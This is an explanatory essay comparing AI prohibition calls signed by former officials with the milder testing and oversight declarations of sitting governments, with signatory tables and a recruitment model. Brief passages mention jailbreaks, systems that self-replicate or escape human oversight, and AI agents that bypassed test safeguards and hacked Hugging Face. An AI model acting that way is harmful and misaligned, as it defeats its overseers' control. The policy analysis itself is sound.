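# Why former officials sign calls to prohibit dangerous AI and sitting governments do not

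## What the calls for red lines and prohibition ask for

Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and former office-holders, including presidents, ministers and security officials, have signed public calls to ban certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Sitting presidents and prime ministers have endorsed only milder texts on testing, oversight and human control.

In October 2025 Mary Robinson, President of Ireland from 1990 to 1997, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In September 2026 the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint call by serving leaders published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies to test frontier models, the most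 capable general-purpose models at a given time, before release and to give independent evaluators access. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to explore a new international institution. It does not ask for a ban. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) presented the endorsement as Irish support for stronger international controls. Three weeks later Martin urged critics of AI to focus on its positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026).

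Someone can consistently want today's models tested and superintelligence forbidden. The two offices also differ, since an Irish president is a largely ceremonial head of state and the Taoiseach leads the government. But Robinson endorsed stopping a line of research, while Martin endorsed checks on it. How much their positions differ depends on the exact wording of the texts.

### Forbidding a use, a behaviour or development

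The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the campaign that did most to spread the term among former officials, defines a red line as a specific prohibition, agreed internationally by states, on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Bans on uses bind different people from bans on behaviours.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website that invites readers to join the campaign, uses mass surveillance to show the difference between banning a use of AI and banning a behaviour. Under a ban on the use, whoever deploys or operates a system may not use it to track people in public spaces, even if it is able to do so. A ban on the behaviour instead requires the developer to build the system so that it will not conduct surveillance, even when a user orders it to or tries to trick it with a "jailbreak"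 (a prompt designed to get round safeguards).

Behavioural red lines would also require developers to show, before release, that a system will stay within the line. The article compares this with the rules for nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extraordinarily low chance of failure before switching the plant on. It says developers of current large language models probably could not show this about their systems, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough and people keep finding new jailbreaks. Developers who failed the test would have to redesign their systems. Taken strictly, a behavioural red line could therefore keep many existing kinds of system off the market.

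How strict a red line is in practice depends on whether anyone can define it. Self-replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval, involves actions that a test could detect. "Power-seeking" is harder to define. A system that gathers extra computing power to finish a harmless task is in some sense increasing its power, and the drafters would have to distinguish that case from the dangerous ones.

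A ban on development goes further than either, because it forbids building the system at all, regardless of its intended use or how well it behaves. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for this kind of ban. The target is also harder to define, since it does not yet exist and the campaigns describe it differently. The statement's preamble describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. That is a lower bar, which a system could meet while remaining worse than people at a fair number of tasks.

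ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies parliaments, defines superintelligent AI in the German edition of its *Campaign Statement* as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Hardly anyone would defend building such a system, so much of the case for prohibition rests on the definition. It would not help a regulator much, because nobody can reliably tell during training whether the finished system will escape oversight.

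A "prohibition statement" is any public text that asks for a ban on a use, a behaviour or a line of development, rather than for testing or oversight. Sitting governments have supported some bans on uses. The EU's AI Act already forbids public social scoring and the use of AI for subliminal manipulation, and UNESCO's 193 member states have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. The clearest difference between former officials and sitting governments is over bans on development.

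### The two calls of autumn 2025

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025 at the United Nations' 80th-anniversary meeting. Its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (a non-profit that advises governments on AI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories include Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia.

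The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and they want the lines to be operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". They don't say which lines. The organisers offer ten examples, six of them uses and four behaviours, but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific one. Scientists and diplomats would have to settle the list. The uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and letting AI pose as a human without disclosure, and the behaviours include helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Two of the four behavioural examples are worded as bans on development. One covers systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and the other covers systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them.

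Leaving the list of red lines open makes the call easy to sign, because a former minister can support the principle without choosing between a ban on autonomous weapons and a ban on self-improving AI. It also makes the call easier for governments to satisfy formally. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. An agreement that repeated this and little else, with some means of enforcement, would arguably meet the call's wording.

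The deadline is also less demanding than it looks. The French version of the Global Call for AI Red Lines has "accord politique international", an international political agreement, and such agreements usually create no legal duties. The organisers' plan for the end of 2026 is either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers from willing states that launches talks on a binding treaty. This falls short of the signatories' literal request for red lines with robust enforcement, because either step would only begin a treaty process. For the treaty, the organisers want a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent oversight body, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

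Neither the call nor any of its ten examples asks for a ban on superintelligence as such, but at least one signatory has described the call as doing so. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones, a British peer, explained why he had joined the Global Call and listed among its aims the prohibition of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. Those conditions belong to the Statement on Superintelligence. Lord Clement-Jones speaks on technology for his party and still combined the two texts, so a signature doesn't reliably show which request a person has in mind.

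The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched that statement one month after the Global Call. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025, so the date on the institute's press release page, 27 March 2026, is not the launch date.

The statement's operative text is a single sentence that would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The sentence has no deadline or addressee, and it mentions no government, treaty or enforcing body. According to the preamble, the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so it is better understood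 as a public show of numbers than as a draft policy.

People close to the statement disagree on whether it is a ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The prohibition could end, which supports Russell's view, but the two conditions for ending it are demanding. It should not be lifted *before* both are met, so meeting them would permit lifting it but not require it. The text doesn't specify who would judge either condition, and nobody has said what share of which scientists makes a consensus, or what poll or vote would count as buy-in.

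Judging by the institute's own American poll, buy-in was a long way off. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed and another 34% would accept it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. (Transformer disclosed that the institute is a donor to its publisher.) In practice, a government that adopted the sentence as policy would be banning superintelligence indefinitely.

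The ban would not affect most AI. The institute contrasts superintelligence with controllable tools for health, energy and education. In her comment on signing, Robinson praised AI's promise for human rights and the planet but objected to the pursuit of superintelligence.

### The two declarations of March 2026

In early March 2026 a coalition of American conservative, progressive and civil society groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of shared principles "for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence" that is addressed to no single government. Its endorsers include the technology institute of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. Its influence comes more from organisations with large memberships than from former statesmen,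 so it is the least relevant of these texts to why former officials sign such calls and sitting governments do not.

The declaration from The Elders is much more relevant. Nelson Mandela founded this London-based group to champion peace, justice and human rights, as Austin recounts in *Mandela’s Legacy in Action*. Santos chairs it and Robinson is a member. On its page The Elders' *Artificial intelligence*, the group describes its part in the AI debate as that of "a moral voice". It brought former leaders together with AI researchers, and the result, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), bears the date 27 March 2026. (The match with the page date on the Future of Life Institute's press release is an easy source of confusion, but the two texts have separate origins.)

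Santos and Robinson signed alongside Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Elbegdorj Tsakhia, a former president and prime minister of Mongolia. They call on governments worldwide to manage AI more urgently, and they reject the claims that technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They want urgent action on military use, human rights and the environmental impact of data centres, and a more inclusive global dialogue in which the United Nations has an essential role. One of their closing lines is "AI is here to stay." They do not call for a ban, set a deadline or use the word "superintelligence".

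The Elders asked for stronger institutions in another statement. They described unregulated AI as an existential threat and proposed a global system, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, with strict safety rules under international control.

So former leaders do not always call for prohibition. In their own organisation's name, these five asked for regulation, and in somewhat vaguer terms than Martin and the other serving leaders used six months later, who at least specified mandatory testing before deployment. Robinson had by then signed the Global Call, the Statement on Superintelligence and The Elders' declaration, all within about six months. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist, had signed the same three. People in this position probably sign any text that they think points in roughly the right direction. A signature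 shows that the person found the text acceptable, but not necessarily that they prefer it to milder alternatives.

### ControlAI's statements for legislators

ControlAI's campaign is older than any of these calls, but its most demanding texts are recent. It began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by members of a community that collaborates with the group. Most of the people it asks to sign are serving members of parliament who hold no ministerial post.

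The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens with the warning by scientists and company heads that AI could cause human extinction, then claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks only that Britain deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a legislator who signs it has not asked the government to prohibit anything.

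Canadian legislators sign a stronger statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls on the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The German edition makes the same request and includes a leftover sentence about what "Canada" should negotiate. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported in September that ControlAI had since drafted a British bill to prohibit superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to propose. The British signatures are on the older, milder statement, so they should not be counted as support for the bill.

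### The texts in order of strength

The ranking below, strongest first, is based on what the signatories want forbidden. Other criteria would change the order. The Global Call is the only text that sets a date by which governments must act, and it covers enforcement in more detail than the Statement on Superintelligence, which has a broader ban. ControlAI's Canadian text comes first because it includes no conditions for lifting its ban and asks a particular government to negotiate it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has no clear place in the ranking because it is a set of principles without one central request.

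| Text | Organiser | Request | Deadline or condition | Addressee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign Statement, Canada | ControlAI | A verified international ban on developing superintelligence | None | Canadian government |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | A ban on developing superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public buy-in | None named |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Three non-profit and university centres | International bans on uses and behaviours yet to be chosen | End of 2026 | All governments |
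| Campaign Statement, UK | ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful systems | None | British government |
| Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good | The Elders | Regulation and a more inclusive global dialogue | None | All governments |

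## Who signed, who did not, and how the lists were gathered

No serving national minister, president or prime minister is among the publicised signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines or the Statement on Superintelligence, though several former ones are. The table groups the political signatories whom the organisers and the press have named, with each person in one group only.

| Group | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence |
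| --- | --- | --- |
| Former heads of state or government | Juan Manuel Santos (Colombia), Mary Robinson (Ireland), Francisco Sagasti (Peru), Enrico Letta (Italy) | Mary Robinson |
| Former ministers | Yanis Varoufakis (Greece, finance), Gustavo Béliz (Argentina), Maria João Rodrigues (Portugal, employment), Maria Chiara Carrozza (Italy, education), Brice Lalonde (France, environment) | None |
| Former security and international officials | Ahmet Üzümcü (chemical weapons watchdog), Csaba Kőrösi (UN General Assembly) | Susan Rice, Mike Mullen, Jon Wolfsthal, Mark Beall (all United States) |
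| Former legislators | None | Seven former members of the US Congress |
| Serving legislators | Anna Ascani (Italy), Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky (European Parliament), Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones (UK), Scott Wiener (California) | Several British and European parliamentarians |
| Other serving officials | Audrey Tang (Taiwan), Adetola Salau (Nigeria) | None |
| Serving ministers and heads of state or government | None | None |

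The Red Lines names come from the campaign's home page, where the Global Call for AI Red Lines shows 65 of its more than 300 prominent signatories with their offices. Nineteen of the 65 belong in the table, eleven of them former officials and eight still serving. (The count leaves out scientists who once held technical posts at international bodies.)

The Superintelligence column is less complete because the Future of Life Institute has publicised only the best-known names. The institute counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hardin names the four American security officials in the press release. The institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* adds the seven former members of Congress, from both parties. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* mentions the serving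 parliamentarians but does not name them.

Robinson is the only former office-holder named on both lists. Otherwise the two campaigns attracted rather different people. The Superintelligence statement drew Americans with a security background: Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The Red Lines call drew former presidents and ministers from Europe and Latin America. None of the four former heads of state or government who signed it led a country with a leading frontier AI developer.

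### Counting the former leaders

The Red Lines campaign claims "11 former heads of state and ministers" on its home page. Nine of the people shown there clearly fit that description, and the campaign's launch release also gave the figure as nine, listing Tang and Kőrösi separately as policymakers. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda that followed the launch, gave the number as ten. Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, is a plausible tenth. The eleventh could be Kőrösi, although he presided over an assembly of states rather than a state, or it could be a signatory not shown on the home page.

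How others have described the group matters more than a discrepancy of one or two people. *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding appeal by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), gives the figure as "10 former heads of state", though only four of the people shown ever led a state or government. Anyone who read just the headline of Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) would have thought that serving presidents had signed. The article ran under a photograph of leaders at the United Nations, but the only leader it named was Robinson, who left the Irish presidency in 1997.

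The Superintelligence press release gives Wolfsthal's title at the White House's National Security Council without the word "former", so readers could mistake him for a sitting official. He left that post in January 2017.

### The serving politicians and officials who signed

Tang comes closest to being a member of a government. The Red Lines list describes Tang as Taiwan's cyber ambassador, a post whose holder represents a government but does not run a ministry. Salau is a special adviser to Nigeria's education minister. The minister did not sign, and an adviser's signature does not commit a government to anything.

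The other six serving signatories are legislators, and most of them already worked on AI or technology policy. Benifei was one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, and Lagodinsky was a shadow rapporteur on it for the Greens. Wiener wrote AI safety legislation in California. Kidron founded a children's digital rights charity, and Clement-Jones is a party spokesman on technology. An AI campaigner would know how to reach these people. Ascani has the most senior title of the six, vice president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies, but she chairs debates in that role and does not govern.

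So holding public office does not by itself stop people from signing, but none of the eight can commit a state.

### Whether any serving minister has signed a ban

Among the published names, no serving national minister or head of government has signed any text that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. This is more certain for well-known ministers, whose names the organisers would have put in a press release, than for obscure ones. Anyone can sign the Superintelligence statement online, so a junior minister from a small country could be among its 71,390 signatories without a journalist noticing.

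Tang signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, in 2023 while serving as Taiwan's Minister of Digital Affairs. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it does not ask for a ban. Tang's signature shows that a serving minister can sign a non-profit's open letter if the request is mild enough. Former leaders outnumbered serving ones there too. The Center for AI Safety also lists Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

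ControlAI's British list includes another case, Naomi Long, who became Northern Ireland's justice minister in February 2024. But she belongs to a devolved government, which cannot commit the United Kingdom, and the statement she supports asks for binding regulation rather than a prohibition.

Serving ministers have made their strongest calls on weapons. Aguirre (2026) wrote in *Statement* that dozens of leaders had called for urgent action on uncontrollable AI during that September's UN General Assembly. The Future of Life Institute, which he heads, also reported that ministers at a New York forum had urged states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The Red Lines organisers give lethal weapons without meaningful human control as an example of a use to forbid, so the ministers were asking for talks on something close to a red line, though their request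 concerned a use of AI and not the development of superintelligence.

### The Canadian legislators

Outside Britain, the largest group of serving politicians to back a text calling for a superintelligence ban is in Canada. In June 2026 ControlAI launched its campaign for Canada to negotiate a verified international prohibition. More than 30 MPs and senators supported it at launch, days before the federal government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

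Most of that total comes from a single entry. ControlAI's page lists twelve legislators individually, followed by Martin Champoux, who signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", an opposition party. His entry must therefore represent about twenty people. It shows the party's position, but not how many of its MPs would have signed on their own.

The twelve are four senators and eight MPs, of whom four are Conservatives, three are Liberals and one is an independent. The three Liberals, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, belong to the governing party and are all former cabinet ministers. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) identifies Evan Solomon as the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Neither he nor any other serving minister is on the list.

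The absence of a sitting minister among the three Liberals could easily be chance. If a fifth of Liberal MPs held ministerial posts, three picked at random would include no minister about half the time. It is more striking that all three are former ministers, since most backbenchers have never been in cabinet, but three people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Canada is one of the few places where we know roughly how many people the campaigners approached. ControlAI had briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. If all twelve individual signatories had a briefing, at most one in ten of those briefed has signed individually. In Britain, where the text is milder, lgonza reports that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting went on to support it. The difference might mean that politicians are much less willing to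 sign a call for a ban than a call for regulation. It might also reflect timing, because many Canadian briefings took place before the public statement existed, while the British campaign had been collecting names for well over a year. ControlAI's German edition has one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves.

### How the organisers recruited

Organisers of open letters do not usually explain how they gathered signatures. The Red Lines organisers have partly explained how they gathered theirs, in a page of acknowledgements and in answers to questions online.

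The acknowledgements of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe recruitment by personal contact. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety drafted the first versions of the call, and two colleagues, Florent Berthet and Manuel Bimich, identified "key signatories". The acknowledgements credit other people with approaching policymakers, civil society groups and AI companies, and Arthur Grimonpont with persuading Maria Ressa to announce the call at the UN. Some signatories then recruited others. The organisers thank five of them by name, all researchers or staff at AI companies and research groups, so recruitment by signatories probably did more to bring in scientists than presidents.

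According to the acknowledgements, Delfina Belli collected "key Italian signatories"; no recruiter is named for any other country. Four of the nineteen political signatories in the table are Italian (Letta, Carrozza, Ascani and Benifei), more than from any other country. It seems much more likely that this is because somebody asked them than because Italian politicians are unusually worried about AI.

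Some former leaders also belong to the same organizations. Two of the four former heads of state or government on the Red Lines list, Santos and Robinson, are members of The Elders, whose own AI declaration carried the names of five former leaders. A campaigner who wins over one member of such a group can get an introduction to the others. Serving leaders often meet at summits, but officials settle the texts in advance and a non-profit has no easy way to circulate a letter there.

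The organisers chose wording that the people they wanted would sign. In the discussion under *Global Call for AI Red Lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a reader complained that the call did not mention extinction. One of the organisers replied that they had hesitated over the word for a long time and deliberately kept it out of the centre of the message, because most of the heads of state and organisations would otherwise not have signed. They had tested the idea of "losing meaningful human control" on early signatories and found it more concrete for policymakers. Some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the call did not appear until late September.

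The organisers adjusted the text until people like the former leaders would accept it. Nobody has described a similar effort to find wording that a serving minister could sign.

The organisers approached governments differently. In its funding appeal, CeSIA proposed meetings with diplomatic missions in New York and Geneva to find a "champion state" willing to push a resolution on red lines through the UN General Assembly. Since the launch, the organisers have held six workshops in five countries, with representatives from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and others. A minister's signature on an open letter would have been a poor substitute for the government sponsorship they wanted.

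The Future of Life Institute chose some of its signatories for their audience. CBS News described the inclusion of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both conservative media figures, as an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's political movement. Max Tegmark told CBS that he had also written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, without expecting them to sign. There is no report that the institute wrote to serving ministers in the same way.

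ControlAI's recruiting is the best documented and the most systematic. It sends unsolicited requests for meetings, briefs each politician in private and then asks for a signature. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). In Britain about three staff members recruited 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings. lgonza found only about one documented meeting with a minister in the disclosures for October 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies. The campaign also briefed the prime minister's office. ControlAI targeted backbenchers and peers, who make up most of its signatories.

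### How much of the gap selection can produce

A selection effect here would be a pattern that comes from who could sign and whom the organisers asked, rather than from what people believe. It would work in four steps.

The Red Lines call addresses governments, so a prime minister who signed it would be petitioning her own government along with every other, when she could instead propose an agreement at the UN. This applies less to the Superintelligence statement, which names no addressee. The Red Lines form accepts signatures from individuals and organisations, and staff review each submission before publishing it. A minister could sign as an individual, but the form has no option for a state. The organisers also decide whom to ask for signatures, and there are more living former office-holders than serving ones.

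By a rough estimate, there are five living former ministers and leaders for every serving one. Suppose the world's roughly 200 states have about 20 ministers and leaders each, or 4,000 in total. If they stay in office for four years on average, 1,000 leave every year. If each then lives another 20 years without returning to government, 20,000 former ministers and leaders are alive at any time.

The number of signatures to expect from either group is

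*expected signers = people eligible × share invited × share accepting*

The table applies this to serving and former ministers. All the inputs are assumptions, including that the same share of each group agrees to sign.

| | Former | Serving, invited at the same rate | Serving, invited at a quarter of the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People eligible | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share invited | 1% | 1% | 0.25% |
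| Invitations | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Share accepting | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected signers | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no signer at all | Almost zero | 13% | 60% |

If the organisers treat former and serving ministers alike, they should expect ten former ministers and two serving ones to sign. Most of the gap would therefore exist even if both groups held the same beliefs. If the organisers invite serving ministers at a quarter of the rate, perhaps because serving ministers are harder to reach or because the organisers want something else from governments, they should expect an average of half a signature from serving ministers. They would then get none about 60% of the time, as on the Red Lines list.

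The 1% and 5% were chosen to bring the first column close to the campaign's own count of eleven, but other pairs would do the same and give much the same result. If half of the people approached agree, as in ControlAI's British meetings, 20 invitations would produce ten former ministers on average. Four invitations to serving ministers would produce an average of two signers, with a 6% chance of none. A single invitation would produce no signer half the time.

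How strongly the absence of serving ministers suggests that they are less willing to sign depends on how often organisers invited them. If serving ministers would never sign, their absence is certain. If they are as willing as former ministers but are invited at a quarter of the rate, there is still a 60% chance that none will sign, so their absence is weak evidence of unwillingness. If both groups are invited at the same rate, that chance falls to 13%, and the absence is fairly strong evidence that serving ministers are less willing. No organiser has published its invitations or refusals, but what is known about the recruiting suggests that organisers asked serving ministers much less often, and the rate could well be below a quarter of that for former ministers.

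ControlAI asked many serving legislators to sign, and many did, including some in Canada who signed a text that calls for a ban. This is rough evidence that some people in public office will sign when campaigners put serious effort into asking them.

Eleven signatories out of an assumed 20,000 former ministers is about one in 1,800. The typical former minister has signed neither call, and probably nobody has asked them to. Nearly all the ministers on these lists are former ministers, but that does not mean former ministers in general want red lines or a ban.

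### What selection leaves unexplained

The way the lists were gathered can explain a missing name only if nobody asked that person or government for support. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked their prime minister in September 2026 to back a superintelligence ban, and the government answered that this was not the right approach. A lack of invitation therefore no longer explains the British government's absence.

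Even a complete record of invitations and refusals would not show what ministers believe. The share who accept depends on both their opinion of the text and the consequences of signing, so a minister who privately favours a ban may have good reasons to decline. The table depends on two assumptions, equal belief and equal acceptance, and the first does not imply the second.

Selection explains least about the texts that serving leaders wrote themselves. In the same month as the British refusal, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. No campaigner chose whom to invite or what the text said. The governments could have included a prohibition on superintelligence but did not. Aguirre welcomed that week's calls and, in the same statement, asked every country to halt the most dangerous development. He mentioned in particular recursive self-improvement,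 in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement.

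## What sitting governments have signed instead

Serving leaders signed two statements on advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, initiated *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which appeared on 21 September. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that ended in a joint declaration by governments and AI companies. Both are political declarations, which state intentions without creating legal duties, and neither forbids anything. But many of the same governments accept bans on particular uses of AI, and some are campaigning for a new one.

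### The September call, clause by clause

The launch list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 signatories from 20 countries (Finland has two) and the European Commission, represented by its president, Ursula von der Leyen. Most are presidents and prime ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, while Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute counted 22 countries. The number depends on whether one counts names or countries, and on the date, because the list stayed open to other leaders.

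The leaders open by noting that capable AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. In their strongest sentence, the leaders then say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Read literally, this is as demanding as a red line, since any system that escaped human control would cross it. But it makes nobody responsible for keeping control, and the three requests that follow are much milder.

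The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. "Mandatory" is the strongest word in the call, but a company can't impose a legal duty on itself, and the leaders don't ask governments to legislate. They also don't say what should happen to a model that fails. Testing before deployment also comes late, since a company could train a system far more capable than people and use it internally for months before the requirement applied. The Hugging Face hack happened during a test, so requiring tests before release would not by itself have prevented it.

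This request would have changed little for some of the signatories, who were asking the rest of the world for roughly what their own law already requires. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the European Union, whose AI Act has since August 2025 required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

Governments and regional organisations are asked to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. These measures would cost money but would not restrict anyone.

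Finally, the leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This last function is the closest the leaders come to setting a line that AI development should not cross. They don't define the thresholds, and the states that met could decide to let development continue, whereas a red line at the same threshold would require the developer to stop.

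In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) also called for liability for companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets, and licensing. A licensing authority would review much the same evidence as the evaluators in the September call, but it would do so before development as well as before release, and it could refuse permission.

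### The Paris declaration

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the governments that signed on 9 November. All except France had also joined the September call. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society and research groups also signed. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments.

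The published versions differ slightly. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version also include verification.

In Paris, some of the companies made their own promises, which are more specific than the leaders' September requests in some places and weaker in others. The promise on independent evaluation is weaker, because developers commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets outsiders test its models, on terms it chooses, could sign this without changing anything.

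The promise on shutdown is stronger than anything in the September call. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use", so the commitment applies long before release. One of the Red Lines organisers' examples addresses the same danger with a ban on systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. The Paris text requires developers to install a shutdown mechanism, while the red line would bar them from building the system at all unless the mechanism would work. The Paris promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and arguably any model that has escaped.

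The governments promise less than the companies do. Both commit to "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with the safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. What this requires varies by country, and it requires nothing where an authority has set no standard. On liability, policy makers "recognize the need" for the law to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. They do commit outright to having secure channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks. The declaration is more cautious than the September call about international mechanisms. Its signatories see value in exploring *whether* a mechanism for cooperating on incident reports would help.

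*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The article also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. This seems to me the more serious gap, because evaluators can measure risk very well and still have no agreed level at which a release must stop.

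### How the wording compares with the calls for a ban

| Text | What it calls for or promises | Who has to act | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign Statement, Canada | Negotiate a ban on developing superintelligence | Canadian government | A "trust but verify" regime |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Nobody named | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | All governments | "Robust", details left open |
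| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Test, evaluate, coordinate, "explore creating" an institution | Companies, governments, UN members | None yet; a future institution might enable verification |
| Paris declaration | Evaluate, disclose, report, install shutdown mechanisms | The governments, companies and researchers that signed | None of its own; national authorities apply their existing standards |

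These texts differ less in enforcement than one might expect. The Statement on Superintelligence has no enforcement provisions, and signing it would place no more legal duty on a prime minister than signing the September call. The governments' texts are also more detailed about who should do what.

The main difference from a prohibition statement is that governments have left for later the decision about what to do with the information that tests, incident reports and independent evaluations produce. Someone who signs a prohibition statement has already made that decision for at least one kind of AI.

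### Governments that refused the milder texts too

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the September call when it appeared. The two countries with the leading frontier developers had therefore not backed even a request for testing.

The American position is the plainest. On 22 September 2026, the day after the call appeared, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, and proposed renaming the technology "super intelligence". *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he also refused to "stifle growth" in a technology he expects to outdo the industrial revolution. He added that the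 Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

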